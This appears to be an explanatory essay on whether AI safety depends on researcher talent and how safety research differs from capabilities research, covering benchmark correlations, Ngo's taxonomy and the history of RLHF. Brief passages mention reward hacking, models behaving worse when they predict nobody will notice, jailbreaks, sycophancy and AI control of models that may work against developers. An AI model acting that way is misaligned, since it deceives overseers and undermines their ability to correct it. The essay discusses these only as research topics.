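# Does the safety of advanced AI depend on how good its safety researchers are, and how does their work differ from capabilities research?

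## The question and the terms it uses

AI safety research is meant to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. A safety researcher might test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, train the model to refuse such help, or study its internal workings for signs of deception. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems perform more tasks, or perform them better. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, do both. People who worry about the risks of advanced AI disagree about how good safety researchers have to be. Some think only a few exceptional people with a deep grasp of the technology can solve the hardest problems, while others think competent researchers under good supervision can do what is needed. The answer affects whom to hire, whom to fund and how far to trust a system that a particular team has judged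 safe.

The question has three parts, which may have different answers. The first is whether safety work needs unusual ability or only the ability that any good research field needs. The second is whether it needs close knowledge of how the systems work inside. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, so no researcher has that knowledge in full and the practical issue is how much a partial understanding helps. The third is whether better research makes deployed systems safer, since a method protects nobody until a developer adopts it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* judges that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If that is right, some of the harm comes from weak incentives and slow adoption, which more gifted researchers would not have changed.

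### How a model is made, and who works on it

A modern general-purpose model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units, called neurons, with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. Developers do not set the weights by hand. During training, an algorithm shows the network examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The network develops internal patterns that its developers did not choose. In an image model, for example, early layers may come to detect edges, and deeper layers may combine the edges into faces or objects. The developers know the training procedure in detail, but they did not write the computation it produces and cannot read it as they would read ordinary software.

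The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI development into six overlapping stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, they train the network on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers may train it further on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from people's judgements of the answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Developers alternate post-training with tests until the results meet their specifications.

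Next, developers build the model into a system by adding a chat interface, filters that block harmful requests or answers, and software that lets the model plan and use tools. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is the system around it. Developers then release the system through an online interface or publish the model's weights, which they cannot later recall. Finally, they monitor and update it. Acquiring the resources to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which limits how many organisations can study such a system during its development.

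Capabilities researchers and safety researchers both have work at every stage:

| Stage | Typical capabilities work | Typical safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Select material that teaches useful skills | Filter out dangerous knowledge and abusive material |
| Pre-training | Make training more efficient | Study how safety properties change as models grow |
| Post-training | Reward correct mathematics and working code | Reward honesty and the refusal of dangerous requests |
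| Testing | Measure performance on useful tasks | Measure dangerous abilities, attack the safeguards, inspect the internals |
| System and release | Add tools and memory | Add filters and limit what the system can reach |
| After release | Correct errors and extend skills | Look for misuse and respond to incidents |

Safety and capabilities research are most alike in post-training, where the same learning algorithm can improve a model's mathematics or teach it to decline a request for malware. Developers still tend to have separate safety groups. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has an Alignment team that studies the risks of its models, an Interpretability team that studies how language models work internally, and a Frontier Red Team that stress-tests systems to find the full extent of their capabilities. Researchers outside the companies can send questions to a closed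 model or download the weights of an open one, but they don't take part in the training run.

### Safety, capabilities and alignment

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes technical safety research as work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". It divides this work into four areas. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm is. Development research finds ways to specify how a system should behave, build a system that behaves that way, and verify that it does. Control means monitoring a finished system and intervening when it misbehaves. Societal resilience prepares institutions for the failures and misuse that the other work fails to prevent.

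Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a similarly broad definition of capabilities research: research that aims to make AI systems generally better at any sort of task. This includes making language models more efficient and improving reinforcement learning algorithms, even if the work doesn't immediately produce a new skill.

These definitions classify work by its purpose. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends another definition of this kind: a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. The paper adds that the field has not agreed on its own boundary. Many people in the field speak as if only catastrophes from future systems counted, and treat research on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. It is also hard for outsiders to check a project's aim, and a project can have effects that its researchers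 did not intend. Anthropic reports frequent debate over whether RLHF, which has made chatbots more valuable as products, "really" was safety research; the company believes it was.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. It is one part of safety, though people often use the words interchangeably. A model that did exactly what its user wanted would still be dangerous if a criminal used it, and effective controls might keep a badly aligned model from doing much damage. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists alignment alongside security (preventing the theft or sabotage of models), safeguards (preventing their dangerous use) and policy. Within alignment research, the company separates work on new training methods, such as RLHF, from work that examines whether those methods succeed, and compares the two to the defending and attacking teams in a security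 exercise.

The distinction matters because some parts of safety probably require more able researchers than others, so an answer that holds for one part may not hold for another. The strongest claims that safety needs rare talent are about aligning systems more capable than the people who oversee them. By contrast, the Singapore contributors regard the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse imagery as comparatively mature, and see the lack of common standards and adoption as the main obstacle.

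### Calibre and its measures

Calibre is a researcher's ability to do valuable work on a given problem. Nobody can observe it directly, so employers and funders look at degrees, citations and prizes. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can run experiments and finish a long project, and a much-cited paper shows that other researchers found it useful. However, none of these indicators was designed to identify people who will do good safety work.

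Prizes tend to go to work whose success is easy to see, which is more common in fields where experiments quickly show whether an idea was right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first theorists of AI risk, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that people who excel in such fields might not do equally great work without such clear feedback. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who rejects much of that essay, made a related point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022): researchers often choose problems just within reach, whereas alignment became a research problem because it is important, and nobody has made sure it can be solved. Success on well-chosen problems is therefore weaker evidence that a researcher will succeed at alignment. Both men argued from the nature of the problem, not from data on careers. Yudkowsky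 concedes that talented young researchers who are interested and have done the reading have better chances than a person picked at random.

Citation counts have different faults. Far more people work on capabilities than on safety, so a paper useful to both groups will tend to be cited more than an equally good paper useful only for safety. Citation counts also miss unpublished research. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish its capabilities research, so a researcher who developed their skills on such projects may have few public papers. The label "safety" also doesn't establish that a paper contributed to safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) includes the complaint that research from safety teams or famous safety researchers often receives the label by default.

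People in the field can judge one another partly on unpublished work and the quality of their reasoning. But *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that Ahmed and colleagues, in a 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community, noted that it relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks a monoculture in its thinking. A close-knit group may recognise the kind of ability it already has more readily than other kinds.

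### How the question arose

In the 2000s, a handful of theorists worked on AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who considered whether AI with general, human-like abilities might threaten humanity's existence. Yudkowsky says he started in about 2001. Such AI did not exist, so the work consisted of argument and mathematics, and there was little to test it against.

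That changed from about 2016, when Dario Amodei and other machine-learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit with setting the early technical agenda. The paper described five problems: avoiding harmful side effects; preventing reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task its designers intended; overseeing work that people cannot check often enough; exploring safely, so that a system learns by trial and error without trying anything dangerous; and behaving reliably in conditions unlike those of training. Researchers could study all five on systems they already had, so people with ordinary training in machine learning could now contribute. Whether they were the people the field needed became a practical question.

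Some companies set up safety teams, but *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) noted that many still had none. Anthropic's founders said a major reason the company exists is the need to do safety research on frontier models. Governments then set up AI safety institutes. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), most of these aimed to do their own technical research and also to fund or join the work of others. By 2025 the field had the equivalent of more than a thousand full-time workers, nearly half of them in non-technical work such as policy and governance.

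The disagreement sharpened as the field grew. Yudkowsky complained in 2022 that the field had filled up with people working on problems where they could appear to succeed, while others thought it needed many more researchers. The Singapore contributors reported in 2026 that developers now use AI systems internally to automate major parts of safety work and oversight. Human ability may therefore come to matter less, or matter mainly in checking what those systems produce.

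### The main answers

Four answers recur in the debate:

- Alignment needs a rare ability to notice fatal difficulties without prompting, which Yudkowsky says he does not know how to train into others.
- Alignment is a machine-learning problem, so progress depends on bringing in the best machine-learning experts.
- Ordinary research talent suffices, provided that experienced people choose the problems well and supervise the work.
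- Safety is part of building the system, as it is part of building a bridge, and needs no separate profession.

Much of the difference between the first answer and the next two comes from a disagreement about how much researchers can learn from experiments. Christiano accepts that the first attempt at aligning a dangerously capable system has to succeed, but he thinks researchers can learn something useful from earlier experiments and failures. The more they can learn in advance, the more the work resembles ordinary science, in which people of varied ability correct one another's mistakes.

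The fourth answer draws on older branches of engineering. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) presents AI safety as an "organic evolution" of traditional research on the safety of technology, with simulations and test protocols like those of aviation. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* cites an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75% of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development. If AI follows that pattern, the people who design a model determine much of its safety before any outside specialist sees it. However, the estimate comes from other technologies, and the same paper keeps a role for specialists. It proposes that safety researchers collaborate with capabilities researchers much as information-security engineers do with other software engineers.

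## How safety research is told apart from capabilities research

People distinguish safety research from capabilities research by the researcher's motive, the team's label, the effect of the work and the kind of question it addresses. Suppose a researcher on a company's safety team trains a chatbot to give fewer false answers, aiming to prevent harm. Her motive and her team's name suggest that this is safety research. But if the chatbot improves only because it has learned more facts, her work has the same effect as a capabilities project. Capabilities researchers also ask her question, how to raise a model's average accuracy. Each test puts a different set of people in the safety field, so a claim about how able safety researchers must be can be true under one test and false under another.

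### Motive and label

The simplest test is motive, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini use to define safety research. Funders can apply it before a project has any results, and it doesn't exclude sound projects that fail. However, outsiders can hardly check a researcher's aim, and some people gain by overstating theirs. *Safetywashing* lists grant applications among the ways capability gains come to be mistaken for safety gains, since researchers seeking safety funding have a reason to describe their work as safety research. Companies have a similar reason when the public or a regulator is watching them.

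A motive can also justify almost any activity. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, considers a team that believes it has the purest motives in the field and concludes that it must build powerful AI before its competitors do. The team could work only on capabilities and still pass a test based on motive. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that a lasting lead over the whole field is highly doubtful, and that even a team with one might reduce risk more by putting extra resources into safety research.

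The team's label is easier to check, but it can mislead in both directions. Capabilities papers may pass as safety research because of who wrote them, as *Safetywashing* argues. And if a pre-training team finds a way to remove dangerous knowledge from the data, the result is just as useful for safety as if a safety team had found it.

Labels on tests cause the same confusion. BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, has two parts. In the ambiguous part, the passage does not contain the answer, so a model that picks the stereotyped person shows bias. In the disambiguated part, the passage contains the answer, so the questions mostly test reading comprehension. BBQ includes the disambiguated part for comparison, but *Safetywashing* found that developers such as Google DeepMind had reported scores on that part as evidence of safety.

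### The effect of the work

Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted to identify safety research by its results. They observe that general ability can help or harm safety. A more capable model makes fewer careless mistakes, but a criminal can do more with it, and it may be harder to control. A higher score on a safety test therefore does not by itself show that a model has become safer overall.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* proposes that safety researchers should improve the balance between safety and capabilities, which means improving safety more than general progress would by default. Suppose model A scores 60 out of 100 on both a safety test and a test of general ability. One researcher turns it into model B, which scores 70 on safety and 60 on ability, and another turns it into model C, which scores 70 on both. Both raised the safety score by ten points, but only B is clearly safer than A,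 because C's extra ability might also make it more dangerous. The paper calls C's gain in general ability a capabilities externality.

As image classifiers become more accurate, they also tend to get better at noticing unusual inputs, which is called anomaly detection. A technique that improves anomaly detection only by raising accuracy adds no more safety than ordinary progress would have. A technique improves the balance between safety and capabilities if it raises detection above the level expected from the classifier's accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask researchers to report both how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it changes standard measures of general ability, such as accuracy on the ImageNet collection of images. More cautious researchers can look for methods that leave general ability almost unchanged.

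Some researchers object that certain safety problems appear only in more capable models, so safety researchers may have to help build those models. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that other people will advance capabilities anyway, and that many neglected safety problems can be studied without more advanced models.

Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, argues in *Defining alignment research* (2024) that nobody can reliably sort research by its effects, because important research tends to have uses that only become apparent as the work proceeds. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars, for example, found laws that also govern objects on Earth. Ngo expects major advances in understanding neural networks to be just as widely useful, and notes that RLHF made language models more capable as well as more obedient. The two measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika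 recommend would miss any use that somebody discovers after publication.

Ngo adds that alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. Those who think alignment is extremely hard tend to regard most existing research as useless or harmful, whereas Christiano has defended the development of RLHF. Two researchers could therefore accept the same measurements of a project and still disagree about whether it made the world safer. The effect test works best for the narrower question of whether a method improved safety in a way that a generally better model would not have.

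### Measuring the overlap with capabilities

*Safetywashing* turned that narrower question into a statistical test. Hendrycks co-wrote the paper, which develops his earlier idea, so it is not independent support for that idea. The researchers used 26 chat models and twelve capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Their analysis had three steps.

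They began with a matrix of scores, *B*, with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that a benchmark with a wide spread of scores would not count more than the others.

Next, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differed most. The weights form the first principal component, *PC₁*, and each model's weighted sum is its capabilities score:

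capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · *PC₁*)*ᵢ*

This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the twelve benchmarks, because models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models in the set, scored 4.85, and the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Finally, they ran the same models on each safety benchmark, arranged the results so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capabilities scores. Spearman's measure uses only the order of the models. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, and no two models tie, then:

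*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / *n*(*n*² − 1)

For example, five models might rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 on one safety benchmark. The differences are 0, 0, 0, 1 and −1, their squares add up to 2, and *ρ* = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, so the capability ranking predicts the safety ranking almost perfectly. On another benchmark the same models might rank 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. The differences are then 2, −1, 2, −2 and −1, their squares add up to 14, and *ρ* = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3, so the capability ranking is a poor predictor of the safety ranking.

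The study reports correlations as percentages, so 0.9 becomes 90%. As an example of a high correlation, the researchers cite the 81.5% between scores on the SAT and ACT mathematics tests, which measure much the same skill. They called anything below 40% low. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
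|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday morality | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Questions chosen because they fooled earlier models | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Quality of conversation, graded by a language model | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Graduate-level science, used in research on oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
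| Users' votes between two anonymous models | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Unequal treatment of groups in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak | HarmBench attacks | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Bias when the passage gives no answer | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Harmful conduct in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Resistance to repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
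| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study largely tracked general capability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are common measures of alignment with human preferences, and a developer could raise its scores on both by training a larger model. A negative figure means that more capable models did worse. They were more likely to repeat a user's opinion, for instance, and they knew more that would help someone build a weapon. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.)

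More capable models were better at recognising what was right, but they did not behave better in the adventure games. This suggests that knowing what is right differs from acting on it. The researchers mention this distinction but warn against relying on it. Arguments about what a benchmark should measure had already proved unreliable, and a test of behaviour could also turn out to track capability.

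Even the choice of formula can change how strongly a measure of calibration correlates with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy, while the Brier score, another common measure, had a correlation of 95.5%. The Brier score adds the squared calibration error to a second term, the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of correct answers at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, and another is right 95% of the time and always reports 95%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their second terms are 0.24 and 0.0475, so the more accurate model gets a much better (lower) Brier score.

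### What a correlation leaves open

A low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good, since a benchmark that scored models at random would also be uncorrelated with capability. The method also assesses benchmarks, while funders and employers usually need to assess projects. If a researcher measures one model's honesty before and after applying a new technique, the comparison may isolate a real gain in safety even if the benchmark mostly tracks capability across many models. *Safetywashing* accepts this in principle but argues that the norm of comparing results on the same model is weak, because later researchers tend to use a larger model to get a better score.

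A high correlation may also mean that a safety property really improves as models become more capable. In that case, the harm from false answers, for example, will probably shrink without much help from safety researchers, who can work on problems that general progress will not solve. The benchmark may still measure something worth having.

The study's strongest conclusion, that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for safety research, goes beyond its data. Alignment theory tries to reason from future risks to present research problems. The researchers' direct evidence on alignment comes from two benchmarks of human preference. Many alignment theorists worry about rare and serious misbehaviour in future systems, and the researchers say that if such cases persist as models improve, today's alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. The study also left out research on model transparency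 and hidden backdoors because these areas lacked established benchmarks. Its results therefore support doubts about particular benchmarks more than a verdict on alignment research.

### Results from newer models

The 26 chat models date from 2024 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for newer ones. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the work, on a larger scale, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and kept the 48 that gave usable rankings. They compared the benchmarks with one another rather than with a single capabilities score. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relation to capability tests was negative, which fits the earlier results on sycophancy and weapons knowledge. The main patterns held when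 the researchers separately analysed models released before and after October 2024.

They also looked at individual answers. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, a statistical model with one hidden ability should predict the answers to both about as well as a model with two. For pairs of one ethics and one capability benchmark, adding the second ability improved the predictions by only 0.012 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The improvement was the same for pairs of capability benchmarks.

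Refusal was the main exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and the capability tests did not account for this pattern. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in a study of eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. Scores on two tests of refusing harmful requests correlated at about −0.7 with scores on a test of answering harmless ones. A single safety factor explained only 47% of the variation and fitted the data badly, so the researchers needed three factors to describe the differences between models, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. This is a problem for any test based on effects, since a method can make a model safer in one respect and less safe in another. Researchers have to name the safety property before they can say whether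 a method improved it.

Results for bias were less consistent. *Safetywashing* had found that most bias tests were only weakly related to capability, but Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was closer to reasoning tests than to other bias tests. This is probably partly because they averaged BBQ's two parts, one of which mostly tests reading. The combined figure matters because it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

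Desai and colleagues also found that a test's format can affect its correlations more than its subject does. Benchmarks on which a language model grades free-text answers tended to resemble one another, whatever they were meant to measure. One multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with other refusal tests. Refusal may therefore appear independent of capability partly because of how the tests are graded.

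The choice of metric can matter just as much. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each is unsafe. The usual score on this test, called F1, correlated at 0.76 with a standard test of general knowledge. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly accepts, correlated at only 0.16, even though it was calculated from the same answers. F1 also had a serious flaw, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models.

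In the same study, small samples gave misleading correlations. The correlation between specificity and general knowledge was 0.85 with nine models but 0.16 with twenty. R-Judge specificity appeared to trade off against another safety benchmark when seven models were compared, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 with eighteen. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the eighteen, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The five-model example above illustrates the arithmetic, but five models are too few to classify a benchmark.

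Capability benchmarks may also have become harder to tell apart. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.79 between twelve of them across 421 models, compared with the earlier 67.5%. The two studies used different benchmarks and models, so the increase is not a clean measure of change over time. In the newer study, all the scores also rise with a model's release date, so several separate abilities could improve together and look like one. The same may be true of safety. If developers add both computing power and safety training to each new model, safety and capability scores will rise together even if neither causes the other.

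The newer results support the central finding of *Safetywashing* that a benchmark's name is weak evidence of what it measures. They also make its 40% line look less useful as a general rule, because changing the metric, the form of the questions or the set of models can move a benchmark across it.

### The kind of question

Ngo proposes sorting research by the question it addresses, rather than by its effects or by benchmarks. He uses two axes, one of which runs from the average case to the worst case. Most machine-learning researchers try to improve how a model performs on average, while alignment researchers mainly want to prevent its worst behaviour, which may be very rare and may occur mostly when the model predicts that nobody will notice. Ngo compares alignment researchers with computer security specialists. Ideally, every software engineer would build secure systems, but in practice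 security takes different skills and tends to suffer unless a team makes it the main priority.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* similarly distinguishes mainstream AI researchers, who try to show what a system can do, from alignment researchers, who have to show what nobody can make it do. If a model passes 99.9% of the cases in a safety test, the 0.1% it fails are more informative, because a claim of safety has to rule out such failures.

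Ngo's other axis runs from engineering to science, and within science from the study of behaviour to the study of cognition. Engineers want a system to work, and scientists want to know how it works. He compares present machine learning with psychology in the 1950s, when behaviourists held that science could describe only what people and animals did, and not what went on in their minds. That approach failed to explain how speakers understand sentences they have never heard before. Ngo thinks the study of behaviour alone will fail for AI in a similar way, since two models can act alike during testing and have different goals. His table gives typical examples of each combination:

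| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling: using more data and computing power | RLHF | Adversarial robustness: resisting inputs designed to cause failure |
| **Science of behaviour** | Optimisation science: how training algorithms behave | Scalable oversight: supervising work that people cannot easily check | AI control: limiting the harm from a model that may work against its developers |
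| **Science of cognition** | Concept-based interpretability: finding familiar concepts inside a model | Mechanistic interpretability: working out a model's computations in detail | Agent foundations: the mathematical theory of agents with goals |

Ngo defines capabilities research as work near the top left of the table and alignment research as work near the bottom right, with a continuous range between them. This puts RLHF somewhere in the middle, which fits the long argument over whether it is safety research. A funder can place a proposal in the table before the work begins, without predicting everything it might lead to.

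The placements are partly a matter of judgement, as Ngo admits, and work in the alignment corner isn't necessarily harmless. Ngo's clearest example of alignment research is MIRI's work on agent foundations, yet MIRI kept some of that work secret because it thought it might advance capabilities. Benchmarks that focus on the worst case also don't always measure something separate from capability. In *Safetywashing*, resistance to jailbreaks was negatively correlated with capability, but ANLI, whose creators also looked for questions that would make models fail, had a correlation of 81.5%.

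A reader replied to Ngo with a revised set of axes, which replaces "worst-case" with "robust". A method must be robust when even one failure would be unacceptable, but it can be fragile when people can tolerate a failure, correct the system and try again. With this wording, nobody has to specify which situations the average covers. The wording also allows for rare failures that have a systematic cause. The reader also proposes replacing "cognitivist" with "gears-level", meaning research that explains the mechanism behind a result. Someone who changes a setting inside a model and reports that its score went up has worked on the internals but has explained very little. "Gears-level" improves on Ngo's term because it separates understanding a system from having access to its parts.

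The same reader suggests two further criteria. Alignment research should deal with people as well as AI, since people are often unsure what they want, and it should aim for precise mathematical statements. According to the reply, although research with these qualities is useful for capabilities too, superficial and fragile methods are often enough to make AI more capable but are unlikely to be enough to align it.

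### How broad the field is

Ngo set out to define only alignment research, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini apply their test, based on what the research aims to do, to all safety research. They count as safety research philosophical work on future dangers, tests of what current models can do, changes to training data, proposals for regulation, and research on social and economic harms.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety excludes work that does not mainly aim to prevent harm, though one project can belong to more than one field. A philosopher who asks whether a company has the right to exercise power through an algorithm is concerned with legitimacy. Work on compensating people whom an AI system has wronged aims mainly at justice, and research on using AI to improve political representation aims to do good.

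Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the definition against two narrower ones. Under the first, safety research deals only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems. They reply that most technical safety researchers experiment on present models, and that small and large harms often have a common cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because both were in its training data. Under the catastrophe definition, two teams could run the same experiments, but only the team that wrote about future systems would be doing safety research.

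Under the other definition, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering and uses its methods for identifying and managing hazards. That definition would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power, although such work has been central to AI safety from the start.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also claim that their definition would do more to reduce harm. They argue that a research community that ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent never has to reject the best project for being the wrong type, while one that favours catastrophic risks or engineering methods might. A critic might object that catastrophic risks would then get less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it would not.

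This argument is convincing about which work belongs in the field but weaker about which work should take priority. It assumes that funders can compare the harm from biased hiring software, which they can observe, with the harm from a loss of control, which has never happened. Ngo's point about disagreement also applies here. People who differ greatly over the likelihood of catastrophe will rank the same projects in opposite orders, and including these people in one broadly defined field doesn't give them a common way to compare the projects.

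Other researchers define safety more narrowly. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits it to avoiding unintended harm when nobody is attacking the system, so deliberate attacks belong to security. That division is familiar from other technologies, but it would exclude resistance to jailbreaks from AI safety, even though jailbreak tests are among those that differ most clearly from capability tests.

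### Who counts as a safety researcher

Motive is the most practical test of who belongs to the field, as long as somebody checks that the stated aim is plausibly connected to the work. The expected effect matters more when deciding whether a project deserves money meant for safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use both tests, judging membership by aim and priority by the expected reduction in harm. Neither test requires a person to work on a team with "safety" in its name.

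The choice of definition affects who counts as a safety researcher. Someone who audits hiring software for racial bias qualifies under the broad definition but not under one limited to catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such people should publish at the same conferences as researchers on catastrophic risk and have a voice in the same political discussions, and that companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. A university scientist who studies the internal workings of neural networks out of curiosity does not qualify under a definition based on motive, yet her work may lie close to the alignment corner of Ngo's table. Researchers on scalable oversight have a clear safety aim, but two datasets they commonly use, GPQA and QuALITY, behave like capability benchmarks.

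Many researchers belong to neither group. Ngo calls work "applications research" if it improves a model at one fairly narrow task and is unlikely to carry over to others. He thinks this describes most machine-learning research, including much of the work at companies that build AI products. He therefore considers common comparisons between the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers very misleading, because they count everyone outside alignment as advancing general AI.

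The definition of safety research also affects which abilities the field appears to need. A broad definition includes auditors, lawyers and social scientists, whose professions already have ways of training people and judging their work. In the alignment corner of Ngo's table, researchers look for rare failures that are hard to produce on demand, and they often have no accepted benchmark for measuring success.

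## How safety research raises capabilities, and capabilities research improves safety

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual example of safety research that also greatly raised capabilities. Safety researchers helped develop it in 2017, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT in 2022. People in the field still disagree about whether that work did more good than harm.

### The origin of RLHF

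In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a formula that rewards the system for what it does. A video game's score can serve as the formula, but a formula for a well-cleaned table is hard to write, and a system may satisfy a rough one without cleaning the table. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues connected this difficulty with concerns that AI systems would pursue objectives that differ from human values. They also had a capabilities motive, since a way to teach goals that are hard to specify would extend reinforcement learning to many more tasks.

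Their method replaces the formula with people's choices. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring each moment of behaviour. If the scores in the two clips add up to *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is:

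*P* = e^(*R*₁) / (e^(*R*₁) + e^(*R*₂))

With totals of 2 and 1, for example, *P* is 73%. If the person prefers the first clip, the reward model's penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person prefers the second, the penalty is about 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce these penalties. Meanwhile, the system learns to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly, and people compare new clips as its behaviour changes. Without new comparisons, the system could exploit mistakes in the reward model.

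The system learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots from human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, although the researchers didn't know how to write a reward formula for one.

Other researchers had already trained systems on human ratings and rankings, and Christiano and colleagues followed the approach of two papers from 2012 and 2014. They extended it to deep neural networks and much harder tasks. The earlier work weakens the claim that AI companies would never have found RLHF without safety researchers, though it doesn't show how soon they would have found it.

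### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to predict the next word in text from the internet. It therefore often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments. OpenAI's Alignment team considered this a form of misalignment, because the model's training objective differed from what users wanted. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, retrained GPT-3 in three steps with the help of about 40 contractors:

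1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The model learned, by reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

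The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When both had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. The final reinforcement-learning run for the largest version took less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing in aligning existing models was more cost-effective at the time than training larger ones, which gave the company a commercial reason to use its safety team's method.

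Under a broad definition of capability, this was a gain, because people could get more useful work out of InstructGPT. But the smaller model did not know more than GPT-3, and RLHF at first lowered scores on several tests of reading and translation. The team called this loss an "alignment tax" and removed most of it by mixing some of the original training into the third step.

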